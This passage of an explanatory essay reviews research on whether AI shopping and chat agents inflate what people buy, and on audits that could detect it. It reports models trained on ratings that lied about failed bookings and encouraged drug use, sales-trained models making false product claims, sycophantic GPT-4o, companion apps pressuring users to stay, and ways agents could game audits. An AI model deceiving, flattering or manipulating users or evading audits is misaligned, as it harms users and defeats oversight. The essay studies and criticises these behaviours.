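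Afterwards, the researchers told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. In the group that had used the persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell from 37.6% to about 32%, which means roughly one in seven of those who had wanted it changed their minds. The search group's share hardly changed and also ended at about 32%. Any extra enthusiasm the chatbots had produced seems to have disappeared once people knew about the sponsorship.

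Perhaps these people wouldn't have wanted the book without the sales pitch, or they may have liked it well enough but resented the trick. People who had seen warnings and labels throughout changed their minds about as often as those who hadn't, possibly because the later explanation presented the experiment as a study of manipulation. Most people who had kept their book before the explanation still kept it afterward.

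These results provide little evidence about extra buying, because every participant had to choose exactly one book and the book was free. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book, even though the typical Kindle price was $7.40. A chatbot that can move such people from one novel to another may still be unable to get them to pay for a novel they hadn't planned to buy.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports better evidence, from randomised experiments in 2023 and 2024 at one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers. The retailer added generative AI to several parts of its business for only some customers or products. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. Improvements to search and product descriptions raised them by 2% to 3%, while the effect in advertising was sometimes too small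 to detect. Fang and colleagues estimate that the successful uses together brought in about $5 more per customer a year.

Sales rose because a larger share of people bought something, while the average value of a basket barely changed. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 visitors used to buy $40 of goods each, a 16% increase in sales would come from eight more buyers spending about $40 each.

Those eight people might have been about to buy the same kettle from another shop, in which case the retailer gained a sale that a rival lost and total spending didn't change. They might have wanted a kettle but been unable to find out whether it would work in their country, which a good adviser on a flat fee would have told them. Or they might not have wanted a kettle until the chatbot made it sound appealing. Only the last case is demand inflation, and the retailer can't tell from its records which case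 occurred. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that competition could offset the gains if the whole industry adopts the same tools.

The unchanged average basket is some evidence that the AI wasn't persuading people to add things they didn't need, but it isn't conclusive, because the average covers different buyers before and after. New and low-spending customers responded most, and if they bought small baskets, they could have hidden an increase among everyone else. Return rates and customer ratings didn't get worse, which suggests that people weren't buying goods they immediately regretted. But these measures would miss people who were persuaded to spend more and were happy with what they bought, like the couple who loved their three extra days in Lisbon.

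The chatbot's control group had no live help before buying, so the 16.3% includes the effect of having questions answered at all. Two of the researchers were consultants to the retailer and a third worked for it. Other assistants may affect spending differently. Guo and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that voice-operated shopping assistants can increase consumer spending.

Retailers' own figures are harder to interpret when they compare shoppers who used an assistant with shoppers who didn't. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a pair of boots is waterproof is probably closer to buying boots than someone just looking at pictures. If 15% of assistant users and 5% of other shoppers buy, the assistant may have caused all of the difference or none of it. A retailer can find out by hiding the assistant from randomly chosen shoppers and comparing their purchases with those of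 everyone who could have used it, whether or not they did.

### Talking people into giving money away

Charitable fundraising is a cleaner test of whether AI can get people to part with more money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Each person first had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, or with a chatbot about something unrelated.

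Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. Participants could give the money to this charity or keep it, so the AI got people to give more than they otherwise would have, rather than just redirecting donations from another cause. A shopping agent would do the equivalent by persuading people to spend money they would have left in the bank.

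The comparison was probably a little unfair to the canvassers, who had to type. In related experiments on political opinions, AI also beat champion debaters, but it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

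People may also give away part of an unexpected pound more easily than they would spend their wages. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and could detect no effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI had prompted a donation without creating a lasting desire to donate. That would somewhat reassure a person who worries about what AI will do to their character, but a brief desire can still lead someone to pay for a cruise.

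### Eight weeks of hints

An AI agent that people use every day could work more slowly, by occasionally saying something favourable about cruises without seeming to sell them. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether this can create a desire to buy something. The nearest evidence comes from politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave some participants a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

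This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive three-question measure showed a small shift. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and a single conversation afterward with a chatbot that openly argued against their view moved their support by 21 points.

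The secret version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When it did raise the policy, it usually devoted about 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity wasn't the whole explanation, though, because people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income heard more of its arguments but didn't change their minds more.

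Timing also explains part of the gap between 1 point and 21. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the other group had last heard the argument weeks earlier, so its effect had time to fade. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved political opinions by 12.9 points at first but by only 1.9 points when the researchers checked again, typically ten months later. If the 21 points faded in the same proportion, about 3 would remain.

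So a chatbot probably can't change people's minds much by slipping a subject into conversations about something else. That is mildly reassuring about an agent that mentions cruises while helping with a tax return, but less so about an agent that people consult about their holidays, because they bring up the subject themselves. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants came to view social media more positively. The effect was about five times as large as that of the secret arguments in the main experiment, and more than half of it remained three weeks later.

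Selling might also be easier for other reasons. The political chatbot had to argue against what people already believed, whereas a shopping agent can build on a half-formed wish for a holiday. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and didn't train it to persuade, while an operator could train a model on its sales. A seller can also profit from an effect that would hardly matter in politics, since selling one extra cruise for every hundred users would bring in a great deal of money. On the other hand, selling a cruise might be harder because the user has to spend thousands of dollars, not just express support for a policy.

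Secret persuasion may also drive away the operator's customers, as the stockbroker's calls do. Participants who had the secret version were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, so an operator that tracked only usage would have missed this. But the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, and ordinary users could have stopped using it.

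## Training AI on sales, ratings and engagement

The chatbots that promoted sponsored books and flights did so because researchers told them about the sponsors. An AI agent can also come to inflate what its users want without being told about sponsors, because of how companies train models and choose between versions of them.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a request, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score might depend on whether the user bought something, gave a thumbs-up or kept talking. If mentioning a second purchase tends to raise the score, the model will do so more often, even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

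Companies also choose between finished versions of a model in A/B tests, the same randomized comparisons that trading apps can use to choose between screens.

### Two versions of a shopping assistant

Suppose a company earns a commission on sales through its shopping assistant, and spends two weeks testing two versions that differ only in how often they suggest an extra purchase. One suggests an extra in 10% of conversations, when it is most obviously useful, such as batteries for a toy. The other suggests one in 20%. The company keeps the version that sold more and tests it against a new one the next month.

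| Month | How often the two versions suggest an extra | Extra purchases per 1,000 conversations | Version kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% and 20% | 20 and 30 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% and 30% | 30 and 36 | 30% |
| 3 | 30% and 40% | 36 and 39 | 40% |
| 4 | 40% and 50% | 39 and 38 | 40% |

If an adviser on a flat fee would have made only the suggestions in the original 10%, then 19 of the final 39 extra purchases are inflated demand. The staff may not know that the versions differ in this way, because they compare only revenue. A two-week test also misses users who get tired of the suggestions in the second month.

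### Models trained to win sales

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches for electronics. Another model played twenty customers, who read two pitches for the same product and chose one. El and Zou then trained Llama and Qwen on the winning pitches. In a variant, they also trained the two models to predict what the customers had thought.

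With that variant, the trained Llama's pitches beat the untrained version's about 56% of the time. The share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, although the models had instructions to be truthful. The trained model said one watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise was from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 out of 1,024. Three repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches found between 18 and 26, so this rise could easily be noise. Misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and simulated audience, which is better evidence that training increased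 it. But in the main experiment, Qwen became less truthful while winning hardly any more sales, so the false claims don't seem to be what sold the products.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. They had to choose between two pitches for the same product, so El and Zou can't tell whether the preferred pitches would have led anyone to buy more.

Later studies conflict on whether commercial training makes models dishonest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained small bargaining agents only to maximise their own gains, and they became more deceptive even though the training never directly rewarded deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents whose companies had an incentive not to pay what they owed, after checking that each model knew the amount. Training that favoured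 the company didn't significantly increase lying, while training for honesty reduced it. The study also tested 18 existing models with a business incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases.

The largest field test found no sign that selling more required deception. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent from the company Tannenbaum founded. Javo was trained on 190,000 pairs of sellers' messages from similar points in conversations. In each pair, the preferred message was followed by progress, such as a booking, and the rejected one by the customer stalling or leaving. Another 34,000 examples taught the model not to invent discounts or product claims, among other rules.

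The trial randomized 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having no agent, and returns and complaints didn't increase. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, versus 0.56% for a general-purpose model in the same role. A version trained without the 34,000 examples scored slightly higher on a sales test (7.13 out of 10, up from 7.01), but its success rate on a test of following a shop's policies was only 58%, down from 73%. The constraints therefore seem to have reduced sales only slightly.

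The trial doesn't establish whether Javo inflated demand. As with the online retailer's chatbot, most of the gain came from more visitors buying, and sales records don't show why they bought. Javo also earned 16.9% more per visitor than the general-purpose agent. Combined with Javo's gain over no agent, that would mean the general-purpose agent earned about 6% less than no agent. The margins of error are wide enough that the general-purpose agent may have made no difference.

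### The number that training rewards

Training a model to earn more can reduce how much it sells. *Learning to Sell* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to bargain with several buyers. In one simulated market with five buyers and three items, training raised the seller's share of the gains from trade from 31% to 59%, while the share of items it sold fell from 89.5% to 80.6%. An operator paid a percentage of the seller's profit would welcome that change, but one paid a fixed fee per sale would not.

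In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They tended to like an answer less when the advertisement was easier to notice. Training a model on users' preferences would therefore tend to make advertisements less prominent, while training it on how many people notice them would tend to make them more prominent.

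Rewarding an AI agent for users' ratings instead of sales lets people mark it down for wasting their money, but some people give high ratings to bad advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users discussed a temptation such as drug use and gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change.

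In another setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but training on ratings now led the model to reduce demand by talking people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

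Williams and colleagues also tried making safety examples up to 75% of the training data, with little success. Their experiments show that this kind of targeting can emerge, but not how often it happens in real products. The models were small and the users were simulated. Real users may be harder to classify.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

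*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when OpenAI A/B tested the update before release, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the update felt off, but OpenAI released it because the test results were good. Many users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

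ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, but OpenAI already treated the share of people who returned daily or weekly as an important measure of success. A company can therefore select for engagement before it has a direct way to profit from it.

### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

People who chat with an artificial friend or partner on a companion app often say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how the apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges.

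On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, never used such pressure. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. That fits the idea that incentives matter, but one exception is weak evidence, and the audit doesn't show whether the other apps' behaviour came from training, instructions or the way people had written the characters.

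De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

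This is unusually clear evidence of demand inflation, because the participants had just said they were leaving, and responses to the polite farewell show what they would otherwise have done. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. An operator that measured only conversation length would count the extra minute but miss these effects.

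### When a system can change the preferences it serves

Flattery and pleas exploit feelings that people already have. A system that learns from people's reactions over a longer period may also gain by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man, Bob, who can have either of two sets of preferences.

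At each step, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he dislikes them and rates them −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates them +100. Doing nothing at every step scores zero. The table shows what happens if the system always shows him conspiracy theories.

| Step | Bob's rating at the time | Total of his ratings | Total by his original preferences |
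|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | +100 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | +100 | −300 |
| 4 | +100 | +200 | −400 |

A system that maximises Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him, although he would have objected at the start. This happens even though his ratings are accurate at every step and the system interprets them correctly. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for permanent changes of preference. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average score than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by making the change. A shopping assistant could similarly gain by turning a contented user into a keen bargain hunter, even if that user disliked the first few weeks of offers.

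The obvious remedy, judging everything by the person's original preferences, would keep sending conspiracy theories to someone who started out believing them, even after a change of heart. Judging by the final preferences gives the system even more reason to change them. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it rewards clickbait, which gets a click today and loses trust later. The researchers compare eight such rules. One of the most cautious allows an action plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case means always doing nothing. Dixit and Norman faced much the same problem when they judged advertising by both old and new tastes.

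There is little evidence that current training methods produce models that plan this far ahead. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harmful behaviour than training over one or two. However, product tests can measure longer-term effects. If a company keeps whichever version brings more people back after two months, it may select one that changed their habits, even if the training rewarded only single replies.

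### The stockbroker's calculation for software

In the earlier model, each hour of calls earned the stockbroker a·m = $60 in commission and lost r = $20 of future business. Effort and conscience were represented by k = 10, so the stockbroker stopped after (a·m − r)/k = 4 hours.

For an AI agent, as for a trading app, k can be close to zero. Every extra hour of calls would then earn $40 more than it lost, and the operator would have no reason to stop unless pushing harder made users leave faster. Suppose the loss starts at $20 an hour and rises by $5 with each hour. The operator then does best with the equivalent of eight hours of calls, twice as many as the broker, and gains $160.

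An operator that relies on short tests could inflate demand much more than that, even to the point of losing money itself. If half of the lost business appears only after the test ends, 20 hours will look best, but the operator will lose $200 by choosing it.

A broker's scruples come mostly from outside the job, but a model's come from training, and training that rewards sales can weaken its reluctance to oversell. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models that wrote out their reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, much as a travel agent might sincerely believe that every client should book ten nights. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, though. Results from honesty training suggest that training can also make a model more scrupulous than most brokers.

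Personal data can raise *a*, the number of extra sales from a given amount of pushing. A good broker knows which clients are anxious or easily flattered, but only among the people they can phone. An AI agent can use what each of millions of users has told it, and push only those likely to respond. This targeting also lowers *r*, because people who would complain are not pushed.

Brokers differ in their scruples, so a client who dislikes one broker can try another, but an AI agent applies the same policy to everybody. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default personality was serving 500 million people a week. If a new version led one in a thousand of them to make an unnecessary $20 purchase each week, together they would spend an extra $10 million a week.

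Reputation could restrain an AI agent more or less than it restrains a broker. A broker who oversells may lose a few clients and their friends, while one embarrassing screenshot can damage a whole AI product. OpenAI heard complaints about its update within days, but those users could see the flattery. It is much harder for users to tell that they didn't need an extra purchase, especially if they enjoyed it.

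Competition may weaken that restraint further. Hirth and Chernew's doctors had reason to treat their remaining patients more intensively when they lost others, and an operator losing users may behave similarly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after OpenAI had introduced a safer and less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He said the new version wasn't connecting with users, and he circulated goals that included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

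### Correcting one model instead of thousands of brokers

The best reason for optimism is that an operator can correct every copy of a model at once. A brokerage that discovers overselling has to retrain or dismiss people one by one, and some will return to their old habits. OpenAI's full rollback of the flattering version of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. An operator can also test a model in thousands of invented conversations before release.

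The operator still has to look for the right problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it before release. It has since promised to add one and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. This should help with faults that affect everyone. It may help less if a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, as in the experiments with simulated ratings, because a general test could easily miss the problem.

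Users may also resist the correction. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. GPT-4o may have offered what they already wanted from a chatbot, or months of agreeable conversation may have changed what they wanted. Asking them whether to keep the model wouldn't reveal which, because they would say yes in either case, just as Bob, once converted, would vote to keep the conspiracy theories.

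## Audits that could detect inflated demand

An operator can't learn from its own sales tests whether its AI agent inflates demand, because a well-matched purchase and a needless one both count as sales. That is why Fang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the online retailer's extra sales came from persuasion.

Reading the conversations helps less than one might expect. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, went through 317 stored conversations with AI assistants and found 67 in which someone was trying to buy or book something. The assistants suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them and never advised anyone to drop or postpone the purchase. Some of those people might have been better off waiting, but more than half wanted somewhere to stay, and a traveller usually does need a bed. Only 18 conversations contained a later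 message about the same purchase, and no user reported buying anything or giving up the idea. (An AI assistant labelled the conversations without a human check, and they came from a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, so the exact counts deserve little weight.)

An auditor therefore needs a comparison with what the same people, or similar people, would have done without the agent's influence.

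### One traveller, two messages

A paired test holds the user and the offer fixed and changes only the agent's message or its incentive. Yao Liu designed *TourMart* to do this for AI travel agents. The test has five steps:

1. A language model plays the travel agency. It has instructions to maximise commission, and it writes a message recommending a package of flight and hotel to an invented traveller.
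2. A template produces a plain message about the same package, with only the price, the commission rate and any extras.
3. Another language model plays the traveller. It reads each message and scores how well the package seems to fit, how much it trusts the message, and how risky and how urgent the purchase feels.
4. A fixed formula turns the scores into a decision to accept or refuse.
5. The auditor counts how many more packages the traveller accepts after the sales message than after the plain one.

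Suppose a traveller has a budget of $2,000, and the package is worth $50 more to her than it costs. She accepts only if the package seems to leave her at least $100 better off. The formula adds or subtracts money according to the scores, which run from −1 to 1. This table uses Liu's weights and invented scores.

| Score | Value of a full point | After the sales message | After the plain message |
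|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | +$60 | 0.8, adds $48 | 0, adds nothing |
| Trust | +$30 | 0.9, adds $27 | 0.9, adds $27 |
| Risk | −$50 | 0, no change | 0, no change |
| Urgency | +$20 | 0.5, adds $10 | 0, adds nothing |
| Total | | $85 | $27 |

With the sales message, the package seems to leave her $135 better off and she accepts. With the plain message it seems to leave her only $77 better off, so she refuses.

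Liu ran 143 such pairs. When a Qwen model played the traveller, it accepted 81 packages after the sales message and 70 after the plain one, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. The sales message turned a refusal into an acceptance in 12 pairs and an acceptance into a refusal in one. If the messages made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about three times in a thousand. When a Llama model played the traveller, the sales message turned five refusals into acceptances and no acceptances into refusals. That is a difference of 3.50 points, but five pairs are too few to rule out chance. In a later run with 270 pairs, the counts were eight and zero, a difference of 2.96 points, which chance would rarely produce.

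*TourMart* calls this steering, but the package is the same in both messages, so the agent can't move the traveller to a better-paying one. The test measures extra acceptances, which is closer to demand inflation but not quite the same, because a real traveller who refuses one package may book another elsewhere.

The travellers are language models, and no person has taken the test. Liu also chose borderline cases, in which a message could plausibly change the decision, so the 7.69-point difference is much larger than one would expect across all travellers. The size of the difference also depends on the formula Liu set. With the weights tripled and a higher limit on how much a message can add, the same messages produced a difference of 10.49 points. The result is therefore better evidence of which of two agents is pushier than of how many extra holidays either would sell.

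The plain message is also a poor stand-in for advice from an agent with no stake, because it contains no advice. A sales message that truthfully pointed out a convenient airport would therefore count against the agent. Liu had written other instructions that told the model to maximise the traveller's welfare, but didn't use them in this comparison. Messages written under them would have come much closer to the flat-fee benchmark.

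An operator could pass a test like this by shifting the sales pressure to something the test doesn't measure. If the agent first picks a ten-night package and then describes it neutrally, the paired messages will look almost the same. An agent could also spread its sales pitch over several conversations, while the test covers only one message.

### Changing the commission

An auditor can also keep the request the same and change what the agent's operator would earn. Suppose the couple going to Lisbon ask how long to stay, and the auditor runs their request hundreds of times with commissions of zero, 5%, 10% and 15%. If the agent suggests an average of seven nights at zero and eight at 15%, the extra night is hard to explain as good advice, because only the commission changed.

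This test is easy to run and gives clear results when an agent knows the commission and responds to it. But it can clear an agent that does inflate demand. If the operator trained the model on sales, the model may suggest the tenth night whatever commission its instructions mention. The models in Wu and colleagues' flight test responded inconsistently to the size of the commission. An operator that expected this audit could leave the commission out of the agent's instructions and reward sales during training instead.

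### Customers who need nothing

Researchers have sent trained customers to financial advisers, taxi drivers and dentists, and an auditor can test an AI agent the same way far more cheaply. The most useful test customers are those who shouldn't buy anything. For example, a customer might say that their running shoes are two months old and comfortable, and ask how to lace them for a wide foot. An agent that replies with a link to new shoes is probably recommending more than a flat-fee adviser would.

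The auditor must write cases with a clear right answer, which leaves out most ordinary shopping. Test customers also lack the months of conversations a real user may have had with the agent, and they may miss pressure on a small group. Suppose an agent pushes only the most suggestible 2% of users, as the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to do. If the auditor sends 50 customers who resemble ordinary users, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to that group. With 150 customers the chance falls to 5%, but a few bad answers among 150 could still look like accidents. It would be better to create many test customers who seem anxious, lonely or fond of bargains.

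An operator could game this audit if its agent could tell test customers from real ones. Accounts with no purchase history are easy to recognise, so auditors would do better to borrow the accounts of willing users.

Real shoppers spending real money give stronger evidence than scripted shoppers. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some ChatGPT or Gemini, and some a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget. The people who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched, and the steering version added over €1 on average. Their purchases had no better ratings. They also said they trusted the tool less and found the task harder, so a survey of users' trust wouldn't have revealed the extra spending.

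Everyone in this experiment had to buy something, so it could detect whether people bought a more expensive T-shirt, but not whether they bought one they didn't need. A better test of inflated demand would let people buy nothing and keep all €15.

Zac and Gal also found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in the conversations with moderate accuracy. An operator could screen every conversation this way, but at that accuracy there would be many false alarms. If 20 in every 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and the screening model catches three-quarters of them but also flags a quarter of the rest, it would flag 15 manipulative conversations and 245 others. Screening can help an auditor choose which conversations to read, but it can't measure how much the agent inflated demand. An operator could also train its agent until the screening model no longer flagged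 its conversations.

### Withholding the agent's suggestions

The most direct evidence would come from a holdout. The operator randomly chooses some users, switches off the agent's purchase suggestions for them and changes nothing else. After several months, an auditor compares how much the two groups spent in all shops, including those with no connection to the agent. If the agent only moved purchases from one shop to another, total spending would be the same in both groups.

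Some of any extra spending may come from good advice. To measure how much, the auditor can add a third group that gets suggestions from an equally capable version of the agent that earns nothing from sales and was never rewarded for them in training. Suppose users spend an average of $500 a month without suggestions, $507 with the version that has no stake and $515 with the ordinary agent. Good advice then accounts for $7 of the $15 increase and inflation for $8. Audits of human advisers can't approximate the flat-fee benchmark as closely, because an auditor can't create a copy of a stockbroker that has never earned a commission.

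Companies already run holdouts that last for years. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no advertisements to a randomly chosen group, which made up 0.5% of its users in 2022. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside this group and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month. The typical user without advertisements wanted $31.95, compared with $31.04 for the typical user with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the study.

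That result doesn't show whether the advertisements made people buy more. Someone who buys an unnecessary lamp through Facebook may value Facebook just as much as before. Collis's slides, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, list purchases made through advertisements among the things a full analysis should also cover. The company has had the right group of users to test this for over a decade, but the study examined a different question.

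A holdout needs to run for a long time because people react slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment that varied the number of audio advertisements on Pandora, a music service. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the advertisements as a month-long test would have suggested. The effect of an agent's suggestions could likewise grow as habits form, or shrink as users learn to ignore them.

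An operator could make a holdout look reassuring by ending it early. It could also switch off only the agent's explicit suggestions for the holdout group, leaving the sales pressure in its ordinary answers. If the agent tells both groups that a stained rug can't be cleaned, both will buy more rugs and the comparison will show no difference.

### How many users a holdout needs

People's spending varies so much that a small holdout would reveal little. Suppose average spending is $500 a month, the standard deviation is also $500, and the auditor wants to detect a rise of 3%, or $15. A common rule, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use, is that a study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error. With n users in each group, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation times √(2/n). Setting $15 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

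n = 2 × (2.8 × 500 / 15)² ≈ 17,400

users in each group. To detect only the $8 of inflation in the example with three groups, the auditor would need about 61,000 in each.

These numbers assume fairly steady spending. Purchases from a single shop over a few weeks vary far more, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. In three of the five experiments for which Fang and colleagues had detailed data, the standard deviation was about five to ten times the average. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large advertising experiments and found that a ratio of ten was common. They concluded that an informative test can easily require more than ten million person-weeks of data.

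| Standard deviation, as a multiple of average spending | Rise to detect | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 17,400 |
| 1 | 1% | 156,800 |
| 5 | 3% | 435,600 |
| 10 | 3% | 1,742,200 |

Fang and colleagues' search experiment fits this arithmetic. It included 1.8 million shoppers, and its 2.9% rise in sales was barely statistically significant.

Counting purchases from all shops makes measured spending steadier, but it also makes the effect a smaller share of that spending. If an agent raises spending on household goods by 3%, and household goods are a tenth of total spending, the total rises by only 0.3%. Detecting that takes 1.7 million users per group even when the standard deviation of spending equals its average. Adjusting for each user's spending before the test reduces the number, as long as past spending predicts later spending well.

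A large operator has enough users for a holdout. If its agent has 500 million users, a holdout of 0.5% contains 2.5 million. But the operator sees only the purchases made through its agent, while banks and card companies see total spending but don't know who is in the holdout. A full audit would need both sets of records, which would probably require a regulator's order or users' consent.

Outsiders can run a smaller version without the company's help. For *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay paid American shoppers to install a browser extension that hid Amazon's own brands from some of them. The researchers gave participants a set of shopping tasks, then followed their browsing for eight weeks, including visits to other retailers. People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose similar products and didn't spend more time on other sites.

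The same kind of extension could hide an AI agent's purchase suggestions, but it would work only on a computer. Farronato and colleagues had to limit their study to frequent Amazon shoppers who used the Chrome browser, and only 52% of the people who answered their recruitment survey shopped mainly on a computer. An outside study would also struggle to recruit 17,400 people per group, so it could detect large effects but would probably miss a rise of 3%.

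### Ratios borrowed from stockbroking

Regulators look for churning without running experiments, relying mainly on two ratios. FINRA, which supervises American brokerages, explains both in *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018). The turnover rate is the value of a year's purchases divided by the average amount invested. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the client would need just to cover commissions and other costs.

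A turnover rate of six or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally suggests excessive trading. The client described earlier, who replaced a whole portfolio six times a year and had costs of about 12% of equity, would meet the first threshold but not the second.

These figures are rough guides, because the right amount of trading depends on the client. In one case FINRA cites, a turnover rate of 3.21 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% were excessive for cautious investors. In another, a turnover rate of 9.6 was acceptable for customers who wanted to speculate and could afford the losses. A pattern of selling shares, buying others and soon selling those too can be enough by itself to show excessive trading.

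The ratios help only if somebody looks at them. In June 2026 FINRA expelled the brokerage Reid & Rudiger and barred its two founders from the industry. One client's account would have had to earn more than 111% a year to break even, and Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports turnover rates as high as 17.33. The brokerage's supervisors had reports that could have revealed the problem, but they didn't use them or consider the cost-to-equity ratios. (The firm and its staff settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

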